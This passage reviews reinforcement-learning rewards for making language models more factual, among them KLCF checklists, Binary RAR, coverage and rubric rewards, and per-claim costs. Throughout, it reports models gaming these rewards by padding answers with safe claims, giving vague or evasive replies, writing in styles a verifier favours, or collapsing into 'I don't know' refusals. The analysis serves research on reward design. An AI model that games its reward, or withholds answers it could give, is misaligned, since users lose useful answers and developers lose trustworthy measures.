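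The Baidu researchers also used these labels to train a truthfulness model, which estimates the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14B version was right 83.5% of the time. The researchers left undecided claims out of its training data, although these outnumbered refuted claims about four to one. A true but undocumented claim is therefore not counted as false, whereas VeriScore would count it as false.

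During reinforcement learning, a small verifier compares each new answer with the checklist and counts the facts that the answer states correctly ($N_c$), contradicts ($N_x$) or leaves out ($N_m$). The truthfulness model gives each of the answer's $n$ claims a probability $p_j$. The three parts of the factual reward are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x},\qquad R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j$$

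and their weighted sum is

$$R_{\text{fact}}=\kappa R_{\text{recall}}+\lambda R_{\text{precision}}+\mu R_{\text{truth}},\qquad \kappa+\lambda+\mu=1$$

The main experiments use $\kappa=\lambda=1/4$ and $\mu=1/2$. Unlike F1@K, for which any $K$ supported claims are enough, $R_{\text{recall}}$ depends on the question. For example, a list of true statements about immigration law would score zero on a checklist about the lawyer Leon Wildes.

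Suppose a checklist has 11 facts. One answer states six of them correctly, gets one wrong and omits four, and its claims have an average truthfulness of 0.80. Another answer correctly states only one checklist fact, with a truthfulness of 0.95. Both receive a factual reward of 0.75. On truthfulness alone, the one-fact answer would score much higher, and with these weights the fuller answer's coverage is only just enough to make the rewards equal.

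The total reward has three more parts. A small preference model, which predicts what human raters would like, contributes a tenth of its score. An answer in the wrong format loses one point. A length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches one point at 2,048. When training starts directly from the pretrained model, there is no KL penalty, so the preference model is used to keep the text readable.

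### More facts and much longer answers

The most useful comparison starts from a 14B reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The Baidu researchers trained it with DPO and GRPO, using either FActScore or their own rewards. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall in the table is the number of supported claims divided by 32 for LongWiki or 64 for LongFact, as in F1@K, and not coverage of a checklist. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 judging each pair of answers in both orders.

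| Training | Biography precision | LongWiki recall / precision | LongFact recall / precision | LongFact win rate | Factory-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 50.3% / 53.2% | 40.3% / 76.0% | – | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0% | 50.2% / 53.8% | 40.7% / 76.5% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| DPO, KLCF rewards | 54.9% | 50.5% / 58.4% | 43.2% / 77.9% | 56.9% | 52.4% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 47.2% / 64.7% | 40.6% / 78.0% | 29.6% | 30.2% |
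| GRPO, KLCF rewards | 55.7% | 66.3% / 59.7% | 66.8% / 78.3% | 79.3% | 66.5% |

GRPO with FActScore gave the highest precision on biographies and LongWiki, but its answers lost about 70% of comparisons. KLCF gained less precision on those two sets but far more detail. On LongFact, its recall corresponds to at least 43 supported claims per answer, compared with 26 before training, and its precision was slightly higher.

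The FActScore model's recall on LongFact did not change, so saying less does not explain why it lost so often there. The preference model in KLCF's reward may account for some of the gap between the two models. The tests also count supported claims without measuring their importance, so they cannot show whether the checklist led the model to choose better facts.

When KLCF started directly from the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B, the trained model won even more of the comparisons on LongFact (94.6%) and about as many on Factory-Hard (65.5%). Precision on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. But these comparisons were against the pretrained model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. The trained model's responses had also grown from about 100 tokens to about 700, and GPT-4.1's verdicts were not corrected for length.

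The researchers also ran a more demanding test, starting from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. For this run they replaced the preference model with a KL penalty. Precision rose from 61.1% to 65.0% on biographies and from 78.8% to 80.8% on LongFact, where recall also rose from 41.2% to 68.6%. The trained model won 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory-Hard.

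Asked who the lawyer Amal Clooney is in the published example, the original assistant gets her birthday, Oxford college and American law school wrong. The trained model gets all three right. It also writes several times as much, under headings such as "Professional Networks and Collaborations", and much of the added text would fit any prominent human rights lawyer. A reader who only wanted to know who Clooney is might prefer the shorter format with the corrected facts.

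### What the weights change

The Baidu researchers also varied the three weights, each time training from the pretrained 14B model.

| Recall / precision / truthfulness weight | Biography precision | LongWiki recall / precision | LongFact recall / precision | LongFact win rate | Factory-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 46.8% | 66.1% / 43.5% | 61.4% / 68.5% | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 67.8% / 42.4% | 72.9% / 67.2% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
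| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 69.5% / 49.0% | 74.8% / 68.9% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 57.5% | 69.2% / 51.2% | 78.1% / 70.6% | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 61.2% | 68.1% / 55.2% | 77.6% / 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 43.4% / 67.9% | 64.2% / 76.1% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 36.9% / 72.4% | 63.3% / 79.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With the checklist alone, the model was slightly less precise than the pretrained model on both LongWiki and LongFact, yet it still won 95% of comparisons on LongFact. On Factory-Hard, the win rate falls steadily down the table while precision on biographies rises. GPT-4.1 evidently gave much more weight to detail and presentation than to errors, which it may not have detected. A high win rate in this study is therefore evidence that answers became fuller, but it is little evidence of whether they became more reliable.

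Rewarding truthfulness alone had the opposite effect. On LongWiki the model stated far fewer supported facts, as one would expect from a reward that averages over the claims the model makes. On LongFact it beat the pretrained model on both recall and precision but still lost 63% of comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw the same combination when they rewarded detail without relevance.

The recall term makes the largest difference. Setting its weight to 0 and the other two to 1/3 and 2/3, which is otherwise close enough to the chosen weights to compare, lowers the LongFact win rate from 94.6% to 49.2% and LongWiki recall from 68.1% to 43.4%.

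All the factuality scores rely on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier, which also labelled the claims for the checklists and the truthfulness model. Most of the scores also use the same copy of Wikipedia. A consistent mistake by this verifier could therefore have raised both the reward and the test score.

### The cost of the reward

KLCF needs no search during training because the checklist and the truthfulness model already contain the results of earlier checks. The Baidu researchers timed three rewards on the same 50 answers, using models of the same size on two H100 GPUs.

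| Reward | Searches per answer | Tokens read per answer | Seconds per answer, in series | Seconds per answer, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 57,000 | 198 | 10.6 |
| VeriScore | 33 | 334,000 | 235 | 10.9 |
| KLCF | 0 | 1,500 | 57 | 2.0 |

In actual training, each step involves 512 answers. Generating them takes 35 seconds and updating the model takes about 50. Scoring them takes 1,056 seconds with FActScore and 127 with KLCF, so scoring is 8.3 times as fast with KLCF and the whole step is 5.4 times as fast (212 seconds instead of 1,141).

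KLCF's preparation takes about 20 hours on four GPUs, but each training step is 929 seconds shorter than with FActScore, so training makes up that time after 78 steps. Two passes through the 13,000 questions take a little over 400 steps, or about 24 hours with KLCF and 131 with FActScore. A checklist drawn from one model's knowledge could reward another model for stating facts it never learned, so the paper's description of the checklists as reusable for other models is hard to reconcile with the method's own reasoning. The researchers themselves built separate training data for each size of Qwen.

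### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues released *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* in October 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. Their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), does not split the answer into claims at all. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a set of retrieved passages $C(x,y)$, it is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } y \text{ and } C(x,y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

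The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected prompts whose original answers contained checkable facts. Before training, the researchers ran a Google search on each original answer and stored up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, a keyword search selects the eight passages from these pages that best match the new answer, and Qwen3-32B reads them together with the whole answer in one pass. On eight H100 GPUs, this method processes answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

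The verifier's instructions state that omissions and added information that the passages do not mention are not errors. Most of the claims that VeriScore counted as unsupported in Song and colleagues' sample were merely undocumented, so Binary RAR would not count them as errors. This rule protects obscure true statements, but it also protects invented ones that none of the stored pages contradict. Since the pages come from a search on someone else's answer, claims about other aspects of the subject may go unchecked.

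### Why an all-or-nothing reward might resist hacking

Under a precision reward, a model can make up for an error by adding safe claims. An answer with one false claim out of five scores 0.80, and adding 15 safe claims raises this to 0.95. Binary RAR gives both versions zero. If an answer is already free of errors, adding safe claims gains nothing, because the reward cannot go above one. Chen, Asai and colleagues also expect the binary reward to be less noisy. A change of style can alter how a program splits an answer into claims, which can change a continuous score. The binary reward changes only if the verifier reaches a different overall verdict. When all the retrieved passages are irrelevant, every answer in the group should get the same reward, so the prompt has no effect on training.

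The ICML version adds a theoretical argument that the method makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of every error-free answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. If the original model wrote a detailed correct answer three times as often as a brief correct one, the best policy still does. Plain precision would also reward error-free answers equally, but unlike Binary RAR, it rewards diluting errors with more correct claims.

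Despite this argument, binary RAR still favours short answers, because long ones are less often free of errors. In the earlier example of five claims with falling probabilities, an answer with only the first claim is free of errors 95% of the time, compared with 68% for the first three claims and 16% for all five. The average reward therefore falls from 0.95 for one claim to 0.16 for five under binary RAR, but only from 0.95 to 0.73 under plain precision. An answer with no checkable claims scores even higher under binary RAR, since nothing can contradict it. Binary RAR thus pushes the model towards saying almost nothing more strongly than precision does, and only the KL penalty and stopping training early limit this effect.

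When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Neither happened at 0.003. They do not name the model in this test, but they chose 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. Their main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001, apparently without the same collapse, so the safe setting seems to depend on the model. In the lay summary of the ICML version, they nevertheless write that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers."

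A second difficulty is that long answers are less likely to be free of errors. If an answer has 30 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all 30 will be right only 4% of the time. Training samples eight answers to each prompt, and in 71% of such groups none of the eight would earn the point, so the group would provide no training signal for GRPO. The researchers did not use the binary reward to choose DPO pairs because the answers to too many prompts had identical scores.

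### Results on Qwen3

The table gives the hallucination rate on four tests, followed by two measures of usefulness. WildHallucinations consists of requests for information about people, places and things, many of them obscure. PopQA consists of short factual questions. For the biographies and WildHallucinations, the rate is the share of unsupported claims, and for PopQA and GPQA it is the share of wrong answers. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and the last column averages ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

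| Model and reward | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| + DPO, VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| + GRPO, general judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| + GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
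| + GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 50.5% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 41.7% | 58.7 |
| + GRPO, VeriScore | 61.1% | 32.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 38.4% | 57.5 |
| + GRPO, Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 46.6% | 37.3% | 43.0% | 58.2 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rate on every test, and its 0.8-point drop on AlpacaEval is too small to distinguish from chance. For the 8B model, the average hallucination rate on the two long-form tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In these tests, GPT-4.1 split the answers into claims, a smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked them, and unsupported claims counted against the model. The model therefore improved on a measure that was stricter than its training reward and used a different verifier.

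On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was therefore in wrong claims. The reward gave the model no incentive to add correct ones. The main model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, by contrast, made more supported claims per biography after training, though it started from a different model and used a different checker.

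AlpacaEval answers also became shorter. Even without the correction for length, the win rate hardly changed (59.4% before and 59.3% after), so the judge does not seem to have penalized the omissions. However, the 8B model's score fell from 87.2% to 85.2% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. VeriScore training instead raised the score from 87.2% to 88.7%.

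These results also depend on when training stopped. Chen, Asai and colleagues ended a run if any usefulness test fell by more than 10%, so the preserved scores on those tests are partly a result of selection. They also applied the rule unevenly. Most runs lasted 2,000 steps. They ended the VeriScore run at 1,000 to limit the damage, but the 8B checkpoint they report was already 23% below the original model on AlpacaEval.

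### Is the comparison with VeriScore fair?

The VeriScore baseline rewards only the share of claims that the stored pages support, with no term for relevance or detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues present it as a stand-in for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose headline reward did include relevance. In that earlier study, the win rate fell below 50% with precision alone and rose above it with the relevance term, so one would expect a sharp fall on AlpacaEval from a baseline without that term. The experiment shows that Binary RAR does less harm than a reward for precision alone, but not that it does better than the earlier three-part reward.

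The case is also weaker for the smaller model. Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points on AlpacaEval after VeriScore training, while Qwen3-8B lost 12.5. The DPO model, trained on pairs of responses similar in length, lost only 1.7 points, although such pairs did much more harm in the study by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. That study's questions all asked for facts, while AlpacaEval also includes many other requests, which may hide some of the loss.

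Three further rewards help to separate the effect of the binary score from that of judging the answer as a whole:

- Binary VeriScore gives one point if at least about half the claims have support. The researchers found that it remained sensitive to style and made the model less useful. Padding still helps near the threshold. An answer with two supported claims out of five fails, but two added truisms make it four out of seven, which passes.
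- Conflict-only VeriScore gives the share of claims that no passage contradicts. This removes the penalty for undocumented facts, but the model learned to add true statements of little relevance, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- Rating-based RAR asks the same verifier to read the whole answer and rate its accuracy from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in the styles that the verifier tended to rate highly.

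The first reward is binary but based on claims, and the last judges the whole answer but is graded. In these runs, neither being binary nor judging the whole answer was enough by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues report one run of each, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but each reward failed in the way one would expect from how it is calculated.

In their examples of hacking, the VeriScore-trained model gave general, rather superficial descriptions where the Binary RAR model gave structured and specific advice. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, the general judge raised its rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on such ratings made the 8B model hallucinate more in long answers.

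### Learning to say "I don't know"

The largest gains from Binary RAR came on short questions, where the test prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if unsure. Qwen3-8B rarely gave that answer before training. The figures below are calculated from the error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions that Chen, Asai and colleagues report.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
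|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% → 18% | 49% → 44% |
| Wrong | 71% → 27% | 50% → 28% |
| "I don't know" | 8% → 55% | 1% → 28% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22% → 40% | 49% → 61% |

Correct answers account for about a sixth of the net loss of answers on GPQA and a twentieth on PopQA. Refusing at random would have removed correct and wrong answers in proportion to how common they were, so about half of the answers lost on GPQA would have been correct. The model was therefore partly able to identify questions it was likely to get wrong, but far from reliably, since 60% of its remaining PopQA answers were wrong.

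The trained model kept its underlying knowledge, so users who prefer a guess can still ask for one. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, both slightly higher than before training.

Binary RAR gives one point for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so the reward alone does not explain why the model stopped at this level of caution. Even a model that is 95% sure of an answer earns 0.95 on average by answering and 1 by declining, so it would maximize its reward by declining every question. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. Replacing a confident correct answer with a refusal moves the policy far from the original model for very little extra reward, while replacing a doubtful answer gains much more reward.

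KnowRL, a related method for short questions, gives the model +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward for answering is $3p-1$, so answering beats declining when $p$ is above two thirds. That is a more sensible threshold, but a model that knows few of the answers will still get the most reward by declining almost everything. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* re-ran KnowRL, and every run that used the published code's learning rate or skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning collapsed into refusals. A run that avoided both problems declined only 0.2% of the time near the end of training. The model that KnowRL's developers released declines most questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and its score there rises from 2.0% to 5.7% largely because the metric leaves out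 refusals.

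## Rewards for coverage, question-specific content and stated confidence (2026)

Precision and Binary RAR both penalise errors, but neither score falls when an answer omits something the reader needed. To address this, researchers in 2026 tried rewarding answers for covering particular facts. They also tried applying a fixed penalty to every claim, so that a model raises its reward by omitting a claim only if the claim is doubtful enough.

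### Measuring what an answer leaves out

A reward for coverage needs a list of what a good answer should contain, which F1@K does not have. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a way to build the list from documents. For each question, a program retrieves pages from a source such as Wikipedia or Google Search, a language model extracts facts from them, and near-duplicates are merged. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance ($r_k$, how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience ($s_k$, how central it is to the subject). The fact's weight and the answer's recall are

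$$w_k=\alpha\,\frac{r_k-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s_k-1}{4},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the answer states or clearly implies fact $k$, and 0 otherwise.

For the earlier question about Leon Wildes, the list might have three facts: the Lennon deportation case, with ratings of 5 and 5; the name of Wildes's law firm, with 4 and 3; and his birthplace, with 2 and 2. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the weights are 2, 1.25 and 0.5. An answer with only the firm and the birthplace covers two of the three facts but has a weighted recall of 0.47, while an answer with only the Lennon case gets 0.53.

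Jafari and colleagues tested six language models on biographies, LongFact and a set of more varied writing requests. GPT-4o mini covered 9% of the reference facts for biographies and 43% for LongFact, with all facts weighted equally. The researchers conclude that models are much better at precision than recall, although three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact. Making more claims added little coverage. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but their recall was nearly the same (44.4% and 42.6%), and Gemini's precision was ten points lower. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

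The absolute numbers depend heavily on which pages the program retrieves. Precision on biographies was only 6% to 14%, probably because the verifier had little evidence beyond those pages. Language models made all the ratings, and the study reports no human check of them. No one trained a model on this recall, so it is unclear how well it would work as a reward.

### Coverage as a reward in customer support

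In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) at the technology company T-Tech rewarded coverage during training. Their model, based on Qwen3.6-27B, handles customers' questions about a programme that pays bonuses for inviting friends. It checks customer records and a knowledge base, then answers, asks a question, hands the customer to a human operator or sends the conversation elsewhere.

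The list of facts for each conversation comes from the human operator's reply. Operators can see records that the model cannot, and only 75% of the 8,680 claims checked in their replies were fully supported by the model's sources. The researchers therefore measured coverage, $c$, against only the operator claims that the model could have verified. Precision, $p$, is the share of the model's claims that its retrieved evidence supports. The researchers compared each measure alone with $F_1(p,c)=2pc/(p+c)$, which has the same form as F1@K but depends on specific facts instead of a count.

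The table gives results on 500 past conversations. The hallucination rate here is the share of text answers in which GPT-5.5 found an unsupported statement, a distortion of the evidence or a broken service rule. Intent match is the share of outcomes that addressed what the customer needed.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
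| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| F1, verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1, all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |

Training on precision alone gave the fewest hallucinations but also the lowest intent match. Stoianov and colleagues describe this as more evasive behaviour, because a model can avoid unsupported statements by replying briefly, skipping part of the request or handing over to an operator. They inferred this from the scores rather than measuring it directly. The precision-trained model answered in text more often than the starting model, so it probably evaded more by leaving things out of its answers than by refusing. The reward already discouraged refusals, since an unjustified handover scored zero and a response without factual claims could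 get at most 0.6 for precision.

Adding verified coverage through F1 recovered 6.5 points of intent match but raised hallucination by 7.7 points. Using all the operator's claims raised both further, because the model was then rewarded for repeating facts it could not check.

F1 also has a weakness when coverage is low. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts F1 only from 0.320 to 0.327, so the model has little reason to remove an unsupported claim. An accurate answer that happens to cover none of the operator's facts gets zero. The researchers replaced F1 with

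$$p\,(0.3+0.7c)$$

which rises from 0.352 to 0.396 in the same example and still gives credit at zero coverage. With the rest of the reward unchanged, this lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3% and raised intent match by 1.4 points.

The largest gain in usefulness came from human feedback. Support-quality assessors reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned their recurring complaints into ten yes-or-no checks, such as whether the model had confused the inviter with the invited friend. These checks and a penalty for missing the customer's intent replaced a general score for following the rules. Intent match rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and the hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The final model, with a few more penalties for long or malformed output, had an intent match of 71.5% and a hallucination rate of 8.6%. It hallucinated far less than the starting model, but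 its intent match was still 17.5 points below the starting model's.

GPT-5.5 supplied the scores during training and also judged these results, so the offline figures are not independent of the reward. Scores from three other judge models also showed the final model hallucinating less than one fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's answers. Better evidence comes from a nine-day trial with about 3,800 customers per model. The final model closed 84.4% of conversations without an operator, and the fine-tuned one closed 82.2%. Human assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final model's answers and 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's. In a later test, the final model closed 80.8% of conversations, against 63.3% for the company's older rule-based bot, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours. Neither trial included the models trained on precision or F1 alone, so the comparison between those rewards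 relies on GPT-5.5's judgments.

The nine-day trial also tested a model whose reward favoured answers that followed the structure and tone of good operator replies. In offline comparisons with the final model, GPT-5.5 preferred this model's answers in 74% of non-tied votes. With real customers, however, the model closed 78.6% of conversations, almost six percentage points fewer than the final model. GPT-5.5 had agreed reasonably well with human annotators (kappa 0.63), so the mismatch probably had more to do with the qualities it was asked to judge than with how accurately it judged them.

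### A rubric for each question

Most questions do not come with an operator's reply. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has language models write the list of required content instead. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for the question, using a reference document if there is one. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the two, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. Each point is marked as required or optional. If an answer covers $a$ of the $A$ required points and $b$ of the $B$ optional ones, its coverage is

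$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,a/A & \text{if } a<A\\ 0.8+0.2\,b/B & \text{if } a=A\end{cases}$$

If a rubric has eight required and four optional points, an answer that covers five required points scores 0.5, no matter how many optional points it covers. An answer that covers all eight required points and two optional ones scores 0.9. These rubrics can require facts that the model never learned, whereas KLCF's checklist contains only facts that the model had already produced.

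The rewards combine $C$ with a grounding score, $G$, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than Binary RAR, which allows undocumented claims. One reward also uses $F$, the number of supported sentences, and two use $W$, which is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. Wang and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document to answer from. In the table, "grounded" is the share of answers with $G=1$. That column and the next two are averages over four factuality tests. CL-bench checks answers against its own task-specific rubrics, and the last column is the win rate on creative-writing prompts.

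| Reward | Grounded | Rubric coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| G | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| G + 0.1 log(1+F) + 0.1W | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| C | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
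| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, none | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| G | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| G + 0.1 log(1+F) + 0.1W | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| C | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

Rewarding grounding alone made both models say less, and the DeepSeek model lost more than half its coverage. In early runs its answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers. The generic reward for detail did not prevent the loss of content. On biographies written from memory, the DeepSeek model trained with that reward made only three to five claims per answer, down from about 13. The share of fully grounded biographies rose from 0% to 16% according to one judge and to 41% according to the other.

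Only the three-part reward beat the starting model in all four percentage columns for both models. Some of those gains are very small, such as one point on CL-bench for Qwen. The DeepSeek results support rubrics most clearly, because 0.5G + 0.5C matched the generic reward on grounding and doubled its coverage. The generic reward is modelled on the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but it uses all-or-nothing grounding instead of precision and includes a detail term that their main model did not use. The table therefore does not show that a rubric beats their reward.

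The drop in grounding under the rubric-only reward looks worse than it is, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and equally likely in every claim, a grounded share of 21.4% with 16 claims would mean that about 91% of claims had support, and the rubric-only figures of 9.7% with 36 claims would mean about 94%. This is a rough calculation from averages over very different tests, but it fits the researchers' remark that claim support changed much less during training than the other measures.

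### Why an all-or-nothing gate suppresses needed content

Wang and colleagues argue against multiplying coverage by grounding, $G\times C$, because one unsupported sentence then removes all credit for coverage. They state that such gated rewards did poorly outside the training tasks but report no figures for them. A small calculation can still test the argument. Suppose an answer has coverage $C$ and a probability $g$ of being fully grounded so far. The model could add a sentence that raises coverage by $\Delta$ and has a probability $q$ of being supported, independently of the rest.

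- With $G$ alone, the sentence can never raise the expected reward.
- With the gate $G\times C$, it does so if $q>C/(C+\Delta)$.
- With the sum $0.5G+0.5C$, it does so if $g(1-q)<\Delta$.

If the answer covers four of eight required points, then $C=0.4$ and $\Delta=0.1$. Under the gate, adding a fifth point raises the expected reward only if that point has more than an 80% chance of being supported. Under the sum, the threshold is 87.5% when $g=0.8$ but only 50% when $g=0.2$, which is about the rate at which both starting models gave fully grounded answers. The sum therefore protects required content mainly in answers that probably already contain an error. It also still ranks answers by coverage when every answer in a group has an error, whereas the gate gives them all zero.

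Rubrics seem to work best when the required facts are available in a document. With the three-part reward, the DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 62% to 70% on questions with a document but stayed at about 21% on LongFact, where it answered from memory.

The models that wrote the rubrics also helped evaluate the answers. Versions of Gemini Flash and GPT-OSS judged grounding and coverage, using the same judging prompt as in training. CL-bench added GPT-5.1 as a third judge. Only the creative-writing test used a judge that had no part in making the rubrics, GPT-4.1, and that test measures general writing ability rather than the completeness of factual answers. No people rated the answers.

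### A fixed cost for each claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* needs no list of required facts. The model reasons about the question, then writes a list of claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. If $z_k$ is 1 when claim $k$ is correct and 0 when it is not, the reward for $N$ claims is

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\varepsilon)$$

A correct claim earns $1-\varepsilon$ and a wrong one loses $\varepsilon$. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct therefore changes the expected reward by

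$$p(1-\varepsilon)-(1-p)\,\varepsilon=p-\varepsilon$$

so stating it pays exactly when $p>\varepsilon$. Under plain precision, the threshold depends on the answer's other claims, but here it is a number that the developer chooses. In the earlier example of five claims with probabilities from 0.95 down to 0.4, the best answer contains all five at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the first three at 0.7 and only the first two at 0.85. The study uses 0.6, which makes this the same reward as the +2 and −3 of Kang and colleagues, divided by five.

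The formula has no upper limit, so a hundred safe claims earn ten times as much as ten. To stop padding, a small Llama model checks that the claims are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the trained model's reasoning, and a response that fails any check gets −1. None of these checks targets repetition. The fixed penalty can also be too mild. A relevant response with three correct claims out of ten earns −3 at $\varepsilon=0.6$, so an off-topic response, at −1, would score higher. As with other claim scores, the threshold applies to the chance that the fact-checker accepts a claim, not the chance that the claim is true.

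The confidence scores are not part of this reward; the researchers train them in an earlier stage with DPO, on pairs that contain the same claims but where the preferred version has corrected scores. When they tried to reward correctness and good confidence estimates together, about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. At test time, a program drops claims with a confidence below 0.8, and the model writes its answer from the rest. The final answer therefore depends on this threshold as well as on $\varepsilon$.

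The stages contributed very unequally to the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| After each stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and relevance training | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| + confidence training | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| + reward with cost ε | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

Most of the improvement came from confidence training, presumably because better confidence scores let the filter remove more wrong claims. The reward itself added 0.4 to 1.9 points.

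The study reports a 40% relative improvement on biographies over the model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (65.9% against 47.1%), but it took the 47.1% from their paper. The same untrained Llama model scored 45.7% in this study and 25.9% in theirs, so the two results are hardly comparable.

On a test with reference facts for each question, recall stayed close to the starting model's, and $\varepsilon=0.6$ gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall. At $\varepsilon=1$ the model became too conservative, as expected, because the formula then gives no claim a positive reward. Recall is the main evidence on helpfulness, since the study reports no win rate or human ratings. Llama-3.3-70B judged recall and had also corrected the confidence scores for training. VeriScore supplied the correctness labels for training and measured precision in the tests.

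### Learning the threshold from examples

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, applies a similar threshold without using a reward. If a correct statement is worth $u_1$ and a wrong one costs $u_2$, stating it pays when its chance of being correct is at least

$$\tau=\frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

Setting $u_1=1-\varepsilon$ and $u_2=\varepsilon$ gives $\tau=\varepsilon$, the same rule as before. In practice, the researchers chose $\tau$ by trying several values rather than by explicitly judging how bad an error is.

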